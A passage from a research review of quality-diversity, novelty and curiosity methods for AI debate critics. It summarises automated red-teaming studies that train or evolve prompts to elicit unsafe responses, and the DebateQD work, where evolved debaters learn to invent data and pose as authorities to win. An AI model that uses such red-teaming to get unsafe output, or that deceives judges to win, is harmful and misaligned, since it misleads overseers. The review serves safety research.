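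With reuse, mean fitness was 0.91 and coverage was 0.97. When the model wrote each question from scratch, mean fitness fell to 0.79 and coverage to 0.90. Most of the gaps in coverage were among the short questions. Each stored question scored either 1 or 0.1, so if the averages cover only stored questions, about 90% of them succeeded with reuse and about 77% without it. Reuse also made the questions more varied. Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text's wording overlaps with that of the others, was 0.50 with reuse and 0.60 without.

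Coverage in this experiment includes the failed questions that the search kept as stepping stones. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) separately reports the share of cells in which the search has tested anything and the share in which it has found a verified failure. An archive of critiques needs both figures too, because a filled cell may hold an unsuccessful critique rather than a refutation.

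The similarity filter discarded about 24% of the rewritten prompts. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed it, the success rate rose from 0.92 to 0.99, but the prompts became more repetitive, with self-BLEU rising from 0.42 to 0.79 and the archive compressing about twice as well. The categories overlap, so without the filter the search could copy one effective prompt into many cells with only small changes.

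A full grid therefore doesn't guarantee variety. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained often won by pointing to unjustified steps, and almost any critique could take that form. Without a filter, such a critic might fill an archive with the same complaint under different labels. The filter in Rainbow Teaming only partly prevents this, because it compares each prompt with its parent and not with the rest of the archive. It also compares only wording, so a reworded copy could pass.

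### When a simpler search does as well

Shihab and Afrin tested whether the archive was needed. They attacked a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and so does part of a judge's job. They searched for edits that made a correct mathematical solution wrong but raised its score. The archive's grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five edit sizes, and each search had 45 attempts per solution.

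MAP-Elites found failures in 40% of the cells. Random changes and trying the cells systematically both did slightly better, at 48%. A search for the single most severe failure found failures in only 12%. Spreading the attempts over many kinds clearly helped, but the archive did this no better than a simple list. With 45 attempts and 25 cells, a search can try every cell, as Mouret and Clune's remark about aiming directly would suggest.

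*EliteReplay* (2026) reports a clearer advantage on a much larger archive. It uses MAP-Elites to collect varied correct solutions for training a language model. Mutation increased the number of filled cells from 1,132 after the initial sampling to 2,708 after eight rounds. Some of that increase could reflect the extra attempts, so a second comparison gave plain sampling the same 72,000 attempts. On questions for which both methods had at least two solutions, pairs of solutions from the archive used different strategies, as measured by code structure, 66.2% of the time, compared with 45.5% for plain sampling.

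These results don't conflict. If refutations fall into a dozen broad kinds, telling the critic to try each in turn may work as well as an archive and would be much simpler. An archive should help more when there are too many kinds to try one by one, or when a good refutation of one kind is hard to write without adapting a refutation of another kind. No experiment has shown which situation is typical of debate. *EliteReplay* kept only solutions that had passed a check, whereas a critic's archive would depend on a judge who can be fooled.

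### Training on the archive

An archive of failures can be used for training as well as diagnosis. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search 15 times against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the archives and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The attack success rate on those 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point.

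Samvelyan and colleagues then reran the search against the retrained model, and the success rate went back up to 39%. The held-out prompts were new to the model, but they came from the same kind of search against its earlier version, while the second search could look for the weaknesses that remained. They expect further rounds of searching and training to make the model even more robust, but they did not test this.

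The gap between 0.3% and 39% matters for assessing a proposer trained against an archive of refutations. If the proposer survives the stored refutations and similar ones, it may only have learned to avoid the flaws that the first search found. A new search against the trained proposer is a much harder test.

How well an archive's prompts work also depends on the model that the search targeted. Samvelyan and colleagues tried the prompts from each archive on other models, where they succeeded about half as often on average. Prompts that worked on Mistral 7B succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2, while those that worked on Vicuna 7B succeeded 93% of the time on Mistral 7B. An archive of refutations would probably need regular updating, because the proposer changes throughout training.

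Samvelyan and colleagues did not train a second model on a less varied set of prompts, so their result doesn't show whether the archive's variety caused the improvement. Shihab and Afrin did make such a comparison. Before retraining, their search found failures on 8 of 54 test problems. After they retrained the reward model on failures from the archive, the search found failures on 2 to 4 problems, depending on the run. Training on the same number of random failures, or on only the most severe ones, reduced this to 2 problems.

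The improvement in that experiment therefore came from training on failures, whether or not an archive had collected them. But all the failures the search found for training belonged to just one of the five kinds, so the archive had little variety. This weakens the result as evidence against the value of variety.

Rainbow Teaming has been used in practice despite these open questions. Samvelyan (2024) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, that the method helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

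### What later versions changed

Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell, so it can't collect more prompts than its grid has cells. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit. It writes up to 20 candidates in each iteration, scores each one individually instead of using a judge's pairwise comparisons, and keeps every candidate whose score passes a threshold. Against one target model, it collected 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

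Both methods scored 0.84 for diversity, on a scale where 1 means no overlap in wording. However, Dang and colleagues calculated the figure for a reduced set that kept only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, because the full set required too much computation. The figure doesn't measure how much the other ten thousand prompts repeat one another, so it doesn't show whether they are as varied as the original hundred.

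RainbowPlus also had much higher success rates. Against the same target and with one set of starting prompts, the best prompt in each cell succeeded 95.55% of the time, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. Some of this advantage may come from writing more candidates per iteration. Rainbow Teaming also did far worse in this comparison than in its own paper, where it succeeded at least 90% of the time against every model tested. Dang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite the prompts, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues used one with 70 billion. RainbowPlus was faster on two of the four target models and slower on the other two.

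Counting solutions is a poor way to measure variety in other applications too. *QD-Rec* (2026) uses an archive to develop recommendations. The archive kept growing, but the average distance between its entries changed little after about the first 100 evaluations, probably because a language model admitted any entry that seemed different from its closest neighbours. Later entries could be distinct from one another and still lie within the range that the archive already covered. A critic's archive might likewise contain hundreds of distinct objections to algebraic steps but no objections to an assumption.

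In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) made the search part of training the models that write the prompts. They train several specialised generators by reinforcement learning. The reward depends partly on whether a generator produces the kind of prompt requested, and a MAP-Elites grid stores examples to train on. They report a QD-score about 26% higher and coverage about 28% higher than earlier methods. Their design is closer to debate than Rainbow Teaming is, because debate also trains a critic rather than only collecting its output.

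Other successors changed what the archive stores. *DéjàQ* (2026) evolves training problems that are difficult but still solvable. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves labelled strategies instead of prompt wording. People can then easily see what each cell contains, but the search has fewer possibilities to explore.

Similarly, an archive of refutations could store complete critiques or short instructions such as "check whether any divisor might be zero". A complete critique usually applies to only one proof, whereas an instruction can be tried on the next one, so it is more likely to serve as a stepping stone when the claims keep changing. The critic would still have to turn the instruction into a specific objection.

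Most of these methods need someone to define the categories before the search begins. Mouret and Clune saw this as a drawback of MAP-Elites, since a fixed grid cannot add a type of cell that nobody thought of, and both Samvelyan and colleagues and Dang and colleagues list it among their limitations. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) instead groups prompts into "species" by how compatible their texts are, so no one has to name the categories in advance. However, two prompts can differ in wording and still exploit the same weakness, just as two differently worded critiques can allege the same flaw.

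## How do novelty and curiosity rewards work?

Novelty rewards favour solutions that differ from earlier ones. They don't need named categories, only a way to measure how different two solutions are. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) takes this idea to its extreme with novelty search, which selects solutions for novelty alone, without regard to the goal.

### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

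Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze within a time limit. The conventional search scored each network by how close to the exit its robot finished. But the maze had dead ends that ran towards the exit, so a robot stuck in one scored well, while the correct route first led away from the exit. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive and compare them to a Chinese finger trap, which you escape by pushing your fingers together, even though pulling them apart seems the obvious solution.

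Novelty search instead scored each robot by how far it finished from where other robots had finished. The novelty score of robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed from i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour and dist is the squared distance between the two finishing points. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of robots that were highly novel when they first appeared. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 scores 2, even if it is right beside the exit. One with neighbours at 20, 25 and 30 scores 25.

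In the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs. The conventional search succeeded in 3, and choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so choosing them by distance to the exit worked no better than chance. In the easier maze both searches always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the conventional search about 56,000.

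Novelty search gets out of dead ends because a robot gets little reward for finishing where many others already have, so the search favors robots that finish elsewhere. A robot that gets through an unexplored gap becomes a parent even if it ends up further from the exit. Critics may face the same kind of deception, since a clumsy first attempt at a new kind of objection will usually lose before the judge.

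### Why novelty alone fails in large spaces

Novelty search relied heavily on the maze's outer walls to confine the robot. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, a robot could earn novelty by wandering into a different part of the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the conventional search's 2.

Written critiques are closer to the maze without walls. For any proof, there are endless texts that nobody has yet offered as a critique, and almost all of them are worthless. A critic rewarded only for novelty could keep producing worthless critiques forever.

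The result also depends on what counts as a difference. Lehman and Stanley tried describing each robot only by its distance from the exit, so two robots in opposite corners counted as identical if they were equally far away. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Using a coarse grid that distinguished only 16 finishing areas did much less harm. The search still solved the maze, though it took about three times as long. Lehman and Stanley conclude that a measure can leave out a lot of information as long as it distinguishes the stepping stones, and that it should leave out differences unrelated to the goal. Most differences in wording between a critic's refutations are unrelated in this way.

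### Adding novelty to the task reward

Reinforcement learning for language models usually keeps the task reward and adds a curiosity bonus to it:

total reward = R + λ₁B₁ + λ₂B₂ + …

R is the task reward, each B is a measure of novelty, and each λ sets that measure's weight. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) used this reward to train GPT-2, a very small model, to write prompts that draw toxic responses from a target model. R was a classifier's toxicity score. Without a novelty bonus, a red-teaming model like this finds a few prompts that work and repeats them.

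The first extra term is an entropy bonus, −λ log π(x|z), where π(x|z) is the probability that the model gives to prompt x after instruction z. The bonus is larger for less probable prompts, which makes the model more random, but it doesn't take earlier prompts into account. The other two terms lower the reward for prompts that resemble earlier ones. One subtracts the prompt's self-BLEU, which measures its overlap in wording with every earlier prompt. The other converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts its similarity to the embeddings of earlier prompts. A further penalty keeps the prompts close to ordinary language.

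With all the terms, the model drew about as many toxic responses as before on one task and more on another, and its prompts were much more varied. When Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately, the entropy bonus alone did not make the wording more varied, while the word-overlap term increased variety in both wording and meaning. Raising the temperature during training, which makes sampling more random but does not steer the model away from what it has already tried, also fell well short of the full method.

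Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic responses from a version of Llama 2 trained to avoid them. In one of their published examples, the prompt asks for the most important thing a child can do for a parent. Llama 2 replies that a child can't do anything for a parent, and the classifier gives this reply an 85% probability of being toxic. The reply is odd but hardly toxic, so the search seems to have found some of the classifier's mistakes as well as Llama 2's.

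### Stopping novelty from replacing success

When the reward is a simple sum of task reward and novelty, a model can make up for failing at the task by being novel. If the novelty weight λ is too large, the model writes strange prompts that don't work, and if λ is too small, it goes back to repeating itself. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights need tuning and that the best values may depend on the model and the task.

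In *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the model has to keep its average toxicity score above a chosen threshold, and beyond that it earns reward only for variety and for staying close to natural language. Training raises the weight on toxicity whenever the average falls below the threshold and lowers it again afterwards. Zhao and colleagues argue that a prompt scoring 0.96 is hardly more useful to a tester than one scoring 0.83, especially since the toxicity classifier is imperfect.

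When both methods succeeded about 87% of the time, variety of wording (1 minus self-BLEU) was 0.75 for DiveR-CT and 0.57 for the method of Hong and colleagues. It was 0.04 for reinforcement learning without a novelty bonus. Variety of meaning differed less, at 0.38 for DiveR-CT and 0.36 for Hong and colleagues' method. DiveR-CT's prompts also did better when a second classifier, not used in training, scored the responses.

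Zhao and colleagues then trained target models to refuse the prompts each method had found. The models trained on DiveR-CT's prompts resisted new attacks best. This result supports training on varied failures, unlike that of the retraining experiment by Shihab and Afrin. However, the target was another small GPT-2 model, and the sets of prompts differed in more than their variety.

In debate, a threshold might require the critic to win five of the judge's eight verdicts on average. The critic would then gain nothing from raising an objection from six winning verdicts to eight, and could put the effort into finding another objection. But a refutation that barely met the threshold would count as much as one that convinced the judge every time.

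*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the reward terms for success and novelty instead of adding them, so a prompt that fails gets almost no reward, however new it is. The attacker model writes a series of prompts for each goal, with its earlier attempts as input. Each new prompt gets a higher reward the less it resembles the most similar earlier one.

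They also noticed that attacks on different subjects often followed the same template, such as a request for a satirical opinion piece. So they removed the part of each embedding that represents the attack's goal and compared only the rest, which they call style. The table shows their results for attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. Higher diversity means the embeddings are further apart on average.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
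|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning, no novelty bonus | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity bonus of Hong and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Multi-step training | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Multi-step training, style only | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rates varied a lot between runs, most of all for the curiosity bonus. The diversity scores also overstate how varied some attackers' prompts were. When Beutel and colleagues read the prompts written with the curiosity bonus, they found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". In their own method, the attacker could raise its diversity score by padding its prompts with arbitrary text, so they added a length penalty.

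The attackers largely ignored their assigned goals. The success rates in the table count any unsafe response. When Beutel and colleagues separately counted only responses that met the assigned goal, multi-step training succeeded about 3% of the time. The attacker had learned to elicit whatever unsafe content was easiest to get. A critic told to look for circular reasoning might likewise raise whichever objection usually wins.

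### Diversity rewards in recent language-model training

Since 2025, researchers have used similar rewards in general training, where the aim is to stop reinforcement learning from narrowing a model's answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, replace text distance with a classifier that people's judgements have taught to recognise when two responses mean the same thing. For each prompt the model writes a batch of responses, and the reward for response yᵢ is

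r(yᵢ) × Div(yᵢ),

where r is its quality and Div is the share of the other responses in the batch that differ from it in meaning, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the model writes four jokes about programming and two of them play on the same double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its Div is 2/3. The remaining jokes each get 1.

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way and compared it with one trained by GRPO on quality alone. On a test that counts distinct answers to the same prompt, the original model scored 5.28, the GRPO model 2.08, and the model trained with the diversity reward 5.49. Quality did not suffer, as a judge model preferred the new model's responses to a reference model's 55.2% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the GRPO model. They also report gains over GRPO in competition mathematics, both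 on the first attempt and over many attempts.

In one of their examples, the classifier may be crediting varied reasons as well as varied answers. Before the training, a 70-billion-parameter model was asked four times to name one shop for a leather wallet, and it named Amazon every time. After the training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. The prompt said the user didn't need the reasoning, but every new answer included several lines of it, and the two Bellroy answers differed only in their reasons.

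Comparing a response with the whole batch also causes a problem when most of the batch is bad. Suppose two of a critic's eight critiques make the same correct objection and the other six are different kinds of nonsense. Each good critique differs from six of the other seven, so it gets a high diversity score (6/7 ≈ 0.86) even though it repeats the other good one. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite training examples, avoids this by measuring diversity only among valid outputs. It rewards each valid output for how much variety it adds to the valid set, so two copies of the same objection would get almost no diversity reward. But this requires a reliable way to decide which outputs are valid, and in debate only the judge can do that.

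Other methods still add a bonus but limit it. *CDE* (2025) rewards responses to which the model assigns low probability and caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the task reward, which discourages the model from sacrificing quality for novelty. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) claims a stronger guarantee, based on a theorem that its diversity reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem applies to a single model with a fixed reward, whereas a debater's reward also depends on an opponent that is still learning.

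Other methods measure novelty inside the model. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) bases its bonus on hidden states, the numbers a model computes while processing text. Models trained with this bonus solved about as many problems as the better of a GRPO-trained model and the original model, whether they had one attempt or many.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts the method to tasks without checkable answers. It compresses each response's hidden states to 256 numbers and gives a larger bonus, with a weight of only 0.1, to responses whose directions are rare in the batch. Hidden states might distinguish two objections that share most of their wording, but nobody appears to have tested whether they distinguish objections about different flaws.

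*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) bases its bonuses only on the final answer, not the text before it. This works for mathematics, where there are many possible wrong answers. But a judge can only accept or reject the solution being critiqued, so a bonus based on the verdict would treat all winning objections as alike, much as measuring robots only by their distance from the exit hid where they were.

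It may also be possible to get variety without a novelty bonus. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that variety is the rational response when the reward is uncertain. Its method replaces the single reward with a range of possible rewards and scores a set of actions together. Similarly, a debater unsure what a judge will accept does better to prepare several different arguments than several versions of one. This suits debate, where verdicts on the same exchange often differ, but the method would need an estimate of how the judge might be wrong.

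### Three critiques compared

To compare the measures, suppose a proposer has to solve √(2x² + 3x) = x. It squares both sides, rearranges to x² + 3x = 0, divides by x and answers x = −3. The correct answer is x = 0. Dividing by x lost the correct solution, and squaring introduced a false one, so the argument has two separate flaws.

Suppose the critic has already written, "The solution divides by x without checking that x is not zero." It now writes three more critiques:

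- **Paraphrase:** "Cancelling a common factor discards any root where it vanishes."
- **New true objection:** "The solution squares both sides without checking that x is not negative."
- **Irrelevant text:** "Penguins huddle together during long Antarctic winters."

The first row of the table is a count of words that do not appear in the earlier critique. The other rows show what each measure should produce if it works as intended.

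| Measure of novelty | Paraphrase | New true objection | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 10 of 10 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 7 |
| Improbability to the model | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Embedding distance | Small | Small or moderate | Large |
| Same-meaning classifier | Same | Different | Different |
| Classifier multiplied by verdict | None | High | None |

Scoring novelty by word overlap ranks the only useful critique last. That critique shares the phrase "without checking that x is not" with the earlier one because both point out a missing check, while the paraphrase repeats the old objection in entirely new words. Self-BLEU, which counts shared runs of words, would give the same order. Critiques of unjustified steps can use similar wording but identify different flaws.

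Embeddings should match the paraphrase to the original objection, but they still rank the remark about penguins as the most novel. They may also place the new objection very close to the old one, since both concern a missing condition in a line of algebra. The classifier handles both objections correctly, and multiplying by the verdict removes the remark about penguins.

Even that combination fails on a fourth critique: "A square root has two values, so the solution misses half the cases." The objection is new but false, because the root sign means only the non-negative root. If the judge believes it, it gets the same reward as the true objection, and a better measure of difference wouldn't fix this because the mistake is in the judge's verdict.

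### How a bonus differs from an archive

A bonus based on a growing memory becomes weaker as training goes on. Zhao and colleagues show this for a bonus based on the average similarity between a new text and all earlier ones. If the model almost exactly repeats its last output after t earlier ones, its novelty reward falls by at most about 2/(t + 1), which is 0.0002 after 10,000 outputs. A model that has found one unusual prompt can therefore keep repeating it and collect nearly the full bonus each time. Zhao and colleagues saw Hong and colleagues' method drift in this way.

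DiveR-CT compares each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours, much as novelty search does. Once a prompt has been repeated 16 times, the nearest neighbours of any further copy are all copies too. The novelty reward then drops almost to its minimum, and the model has to produce different prompts to raise it.

In debate, a novelty bonus that compares critiques across the whole of training would discourage the critic from repeating an objection even when it is correct. For example, the critic may have raised "The solution divides by x without checking that x is not zero" many times over a thousand problems, and it may still be the correct refutation of the next one. Comparing critiques only with others of the same solution, as Li and colleagues do within a batch, would avoid this, but it would give the critic no credit for trying a kind of objection it had never used before.

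*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* warns that exploring widely during training doesn't guarantee varied outputs afterwards. Hong and colleagues measured variety over all the prompts written during training, so their figures don't show how varied the finished model's prompts were.

These methods change the model's weights. Later updates may make an old objection so improbable that the critic stops raising it, and nobody can inspect the weights to list the objections it can still produce. Researchers can save everything the critic writes, but a log of a million critiques is hard to search. A MAP-Elites archive keeps the best refutation of each kind where anyone can read it. But the archive doesn't change the critic, so someone still has to train the critic on the stored refutations or supply them during the debate.

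## Has diversity search been tried in debate?

Only one published study appears to have tried quality-diversity search on debate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) introduced DebateQD, which evolves written instructions for debaters without changing the model's weights. The evolved instructions were more varied than those from a simpler method, and debaters using them won more debates. But DebateQD sorts the instructions by style of persuasion, such as logic or flattery, and not by the kind of flaw a debater points out.

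### How DebateQD works

The debates use questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts. As in the human debates that Michael and colleagues held, only the debaters read the text, and one argues for the right answer while the other argues for a wrong one. Each argument is limited to 150 words and the whole debate to 600. Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters debate, judge and write new instructions.

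The instructions belong to seven families: rationality, social proof, authority, liking, emotional appeal, deception and inept persuasion. Reedi and colleagues started with five short instructions in each, 35 in total. One in the rationality family is "You use logical deduction to win debates", and one in the deception family is "You invent data". The search then runs for 20 generations, each with three steps:

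1. The instructions compete in a tournament. In each match, two debaters with different instructions meet in four versions of the debate, so that each defends the right answer and the wrong one, speaking first and second.
2. The program discards the weaker half of each family.
3. A language model reads the survivors in each family and writes new instructions in the same style.

As a check on the selection, the program instead discards the stronger half of the inept family. That family's ratings fell steadily, as expected.

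The tournament follows the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar records. It ranks 35 instructions in six rounds of at most 17 matches, whereas a match between every pair would take 595. The results give each instruction an Elo rating, also borrowed from chess. If instructions i and j have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the expected chance that i wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%.

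A single rating can hide a strategy's weaknesses when strategies beat one another in a circle. If flattery beats logic, logic beats bluffing and bluffing beats flattery, all three could have the same rating, although each regularly loses to one of the others. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which evolves game strategies written by language models, warns that such circles make ratings from a limited pool of opponents unreliable.

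### Evolution against static generation

Reedi and colleagues compared DebateQD with a baseline called StaticGen. In StaticGen, a language model was given three sample instructions from each family and wrote as many new ones as a full evolutionary run produces, 385 in their example. The model was not told which instructions had won and did not build on its own earlier ones. Both methods used the same models and the same number of debates.

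All Elo ratings started at 400. Leaving out the inept family, the mean rating was 544 for DebateQD and 412 for StaticGen. If the two sets of instructions faced each other or common opponents, a 132-point lead corresponds to winning about 68% of debates. Reedi and colleagues also describe the difference as a 32% gain, but that percentage means little because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary.

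DebateQD's instructions were also further apart in meaning, with an average embedding distance of 0.366 compared with 0.296. Some of that difference may come from length, because the average covers every instruction the search wrote and so includes distances between short early instructions and long late ones. In one run, instructions in the rationality family grew from about 10 words to more than 200.

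The comparison shows that feedback from tournaments helps. Reedi and colleagues did not run the same evolution without families, so they did not test whether sorting by family helps.

### The rise of deception

In the run that Reedi and colleagues plot, which used the smallest model and 100 questions, rationality led for most of the generations and passed 750 Elo by generation 16. Deception overtook it in the last two generations, but the search stopped there, so nobody knows whether deception would have stayed ahead. Deception had an obvious advantage in this game because the judge could not look up what debaters claimed about the text.

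In a published example, the deception family began with five different instructions, including ones to lie, invent data and exaggerate one's qualifications. By generation 20, all five told the debater to pose as the leading authority on the topic, and most also told it to stress how many experts agree. The five instructions had become roughly one idea, which overlapped with the authority and social proof families. The program prompted the language model to keep each new instruction within its family, but the published method includes no step that checks whether it did.

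In a run with the 7-billion-parameter model and 10 questions, an instruction's Elo rating correlated strongly (r = 0.89) with how often the judge picked the right answer when both debaters used that instruction. However, the correlation includes the inept family, whose instructions were bred to fail. These instructions are likely to score badly on both measures, which can produce a strong correlation even if the competent instructions differ little.

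### Winning debates or reaching the truth

Reedi and colleagues ran the search with two goals. Under the persuasion goal, an instruction's rating rises when the debater using it wins, whichever answer that debater defends. Under the truth goal, the search rates pairs of instructions. The two debaters still argue for opposite answers, but the pair's rating rises when the judge picks the right one. The rating formula is the same, except that the question's difficulty replaces the opponent's strength.

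They then compared the generalisation gap, which is the judge's accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus its accuracy on new questions. A large positive gap means the instructions work mainly on the questions they evolved on. The table gives the average gap in percentage points for the 15 highest-rated entries from each search, with persuasion first and truth second.

| Questions in each set | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
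|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Persuasion has the lower gap in 10 of the 12 cases. Truth has the lower gap in the other two, which are the 32-billion-parameter model with 100 questions and the 72-billion-parameter model with five. The largest advantage for persuasion, 13.9 points, comes from a set of only three questions. With 100 questions, every gap is below three points. The confidence intervals seem to come from resampling the instructions, not the questions, so they probably don't account for chance in which three or five questions went into each set.

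A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy, since an instruction that never helped would have no gap. Reedi and colleagues do report that the persuasion goal often matched or beat the truth goal on new questions. They attribute this to the goal because, they say, they kept everything else fixed. But the truth search also evolved pairs instead of single instructions, and its language model received different directions for writing new ones. Either difference could have affected the gap. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only goal, because it can reward deception.

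### Styles of persuasion and kinds of flaw

Varied content matters more for a critic than varied style. But DebateQD would count a logical and an emotional version of the same objection as different, and two logical critiques of different flaws as alike.

DebateQD also evolves each family separately, so an instruction from one family never becomes the parent of an instruction in another. In Rainbow Teaming, moving prompts between cells helped the search work. DebateQD therefore gives no evidence on whether one kind of refutation can be a stepping stone to another.

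Reedi and colleagues also did not measure how much of the available evidence the debaters used. They could have listed the passages in each text that settle the question and checked how often the debater with the right answer quoted them, which would be the counterpart of a critic's recall. Without this measure, a rise in judge accuracy could mean that the debaters found more of the relevant evidence or that they presented the same evidence better.

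### Would repeated sampling do as well?

The simplest alternative to search is to ask the model for many critiques and keep the good ones. This works less well the more the model repeats itself. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models repeat themselves on open-ended requests and that different models give similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) re-examines that evidence and finds a more complicated picture.

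They asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. The rest included 23 rare comparisons that together appeared in only 45 responses. The earlier paper had described just two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. A model that could produce only two ideas would need further training to add a third. But if a model can already produce rare ideas, more samples or a different prompt may bring them out, although each extra sample from a critic must also be judged.

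Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings of the request, such as telling the model to work out what most models would write and then do something else. The best ones reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose from 3.3 to at most 4.0, and the change was not statistically significant. Telling a critic to be original might likewise make it use its most common objection less often without finding many new ones.

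Asking for a list of objections may work better than sampling them separately. The prompt asked for one metaphor, but 132 of the 750 responses offered several, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those responses. A critic that has to write five different objections in one reply has the earlier ones in its context, which isn't the case when each is sampled separately. Kenton and colleagues allowed only a single decisive error per critique, which rules out lists during the debate itself, but a search could still generate a list and submit each objection separately.

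*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), which covers about 1.1 million poems from 16 models, makes the case for sampling on a far larger scale. Poems in common forms on common subjects were often repetitive, but the sample also contained original ones, and unusual requests produced variety close to that of human poems. The paper concludes that models can write varied poems but avoid doing so. If the same is true of critics, they could find many of the refutations they now miss. But somebody would also have to check whether each novel critique is true, which isn't necessary for poems.

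### Picking the strongest of many critiques

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, tested something close to repeated sampling in 2026. The group approximated the effect of debate training without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read each critique and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

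An ordinary critic uses one of the 50 critiques at random. A best-of-10 critic draws ten and uses the one that lowers the judge's probability most. The proposer selects among its solutions in the same way, looking for one the judge still accepts after the critique. In some versions the proposer can also write a rebuttal, which is sampled 20 times per critique. This brings the total to about 52,500 model calls per question, at a cost of roughly $500.

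The researchers chose 28 questions on programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles that the model usually failed but sometimes got right. Without a critic, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly sometimes made the answers worse, because the proposer found solutions that only looked right. Adding an ordinary critic countered this on the programming and proof questions and generally improved the proposer's accuracy. Replacing it with a best-of-10 critic gave no significant further gain on any of the three kinds of task. A rebuttal round helped with programs and puzzles but made results worse on formal proofs.

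Arcadia Alignment considers it unsettled whether a stronger critic helps. The questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter, and the estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter. The selection was also fairly mild, since ten draws from 50 critiques include the most effective one only about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18).

A more important limit, when judging the value of variety, is that a best-of-10 critic can only pick from what the ordinary critic already writes. If none of the 50 critiques mentions the flaw, picking the most persuasive one cannot help. The result is therefore weak evidence about a search that makes the critic write something new.

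The effect also varied widely between questions, which the averages do not show. On five of the ten programming questions, selecting stronger critiques did improve accuracy, because the strong ones contained a numerical counterexample. On another question it lowered accuracy, because even the strongest critic could not find a counterexample and selection favoured critiques that persuaded without one.

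In one published example, a strong critique and a weak one used the same test case but reached different results. The proposer guessed a formula for the average number of random steps a walker needs to visit every point of a branching network. Both critiques used a centre point with two neighbours, for which the formula gives 6. The calculation in the weak critique also gave an average of 6, and the critique concluded that the formula happened to match. The calculation in the strong critique gave 4, and the critique concluded that the formula was wrong. After reading the strong critique, the judge gave the solution no chance of being right.

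The correct value is 5, because the walker takes one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and then three more on average to reach the second. So the strong critique reached the right conclusion from a wrong calculation. The two critiques raised the same kind of objection about the same case and differed only in their arithmetic, so a program that did the calculation would have helped here, but more variety would not.

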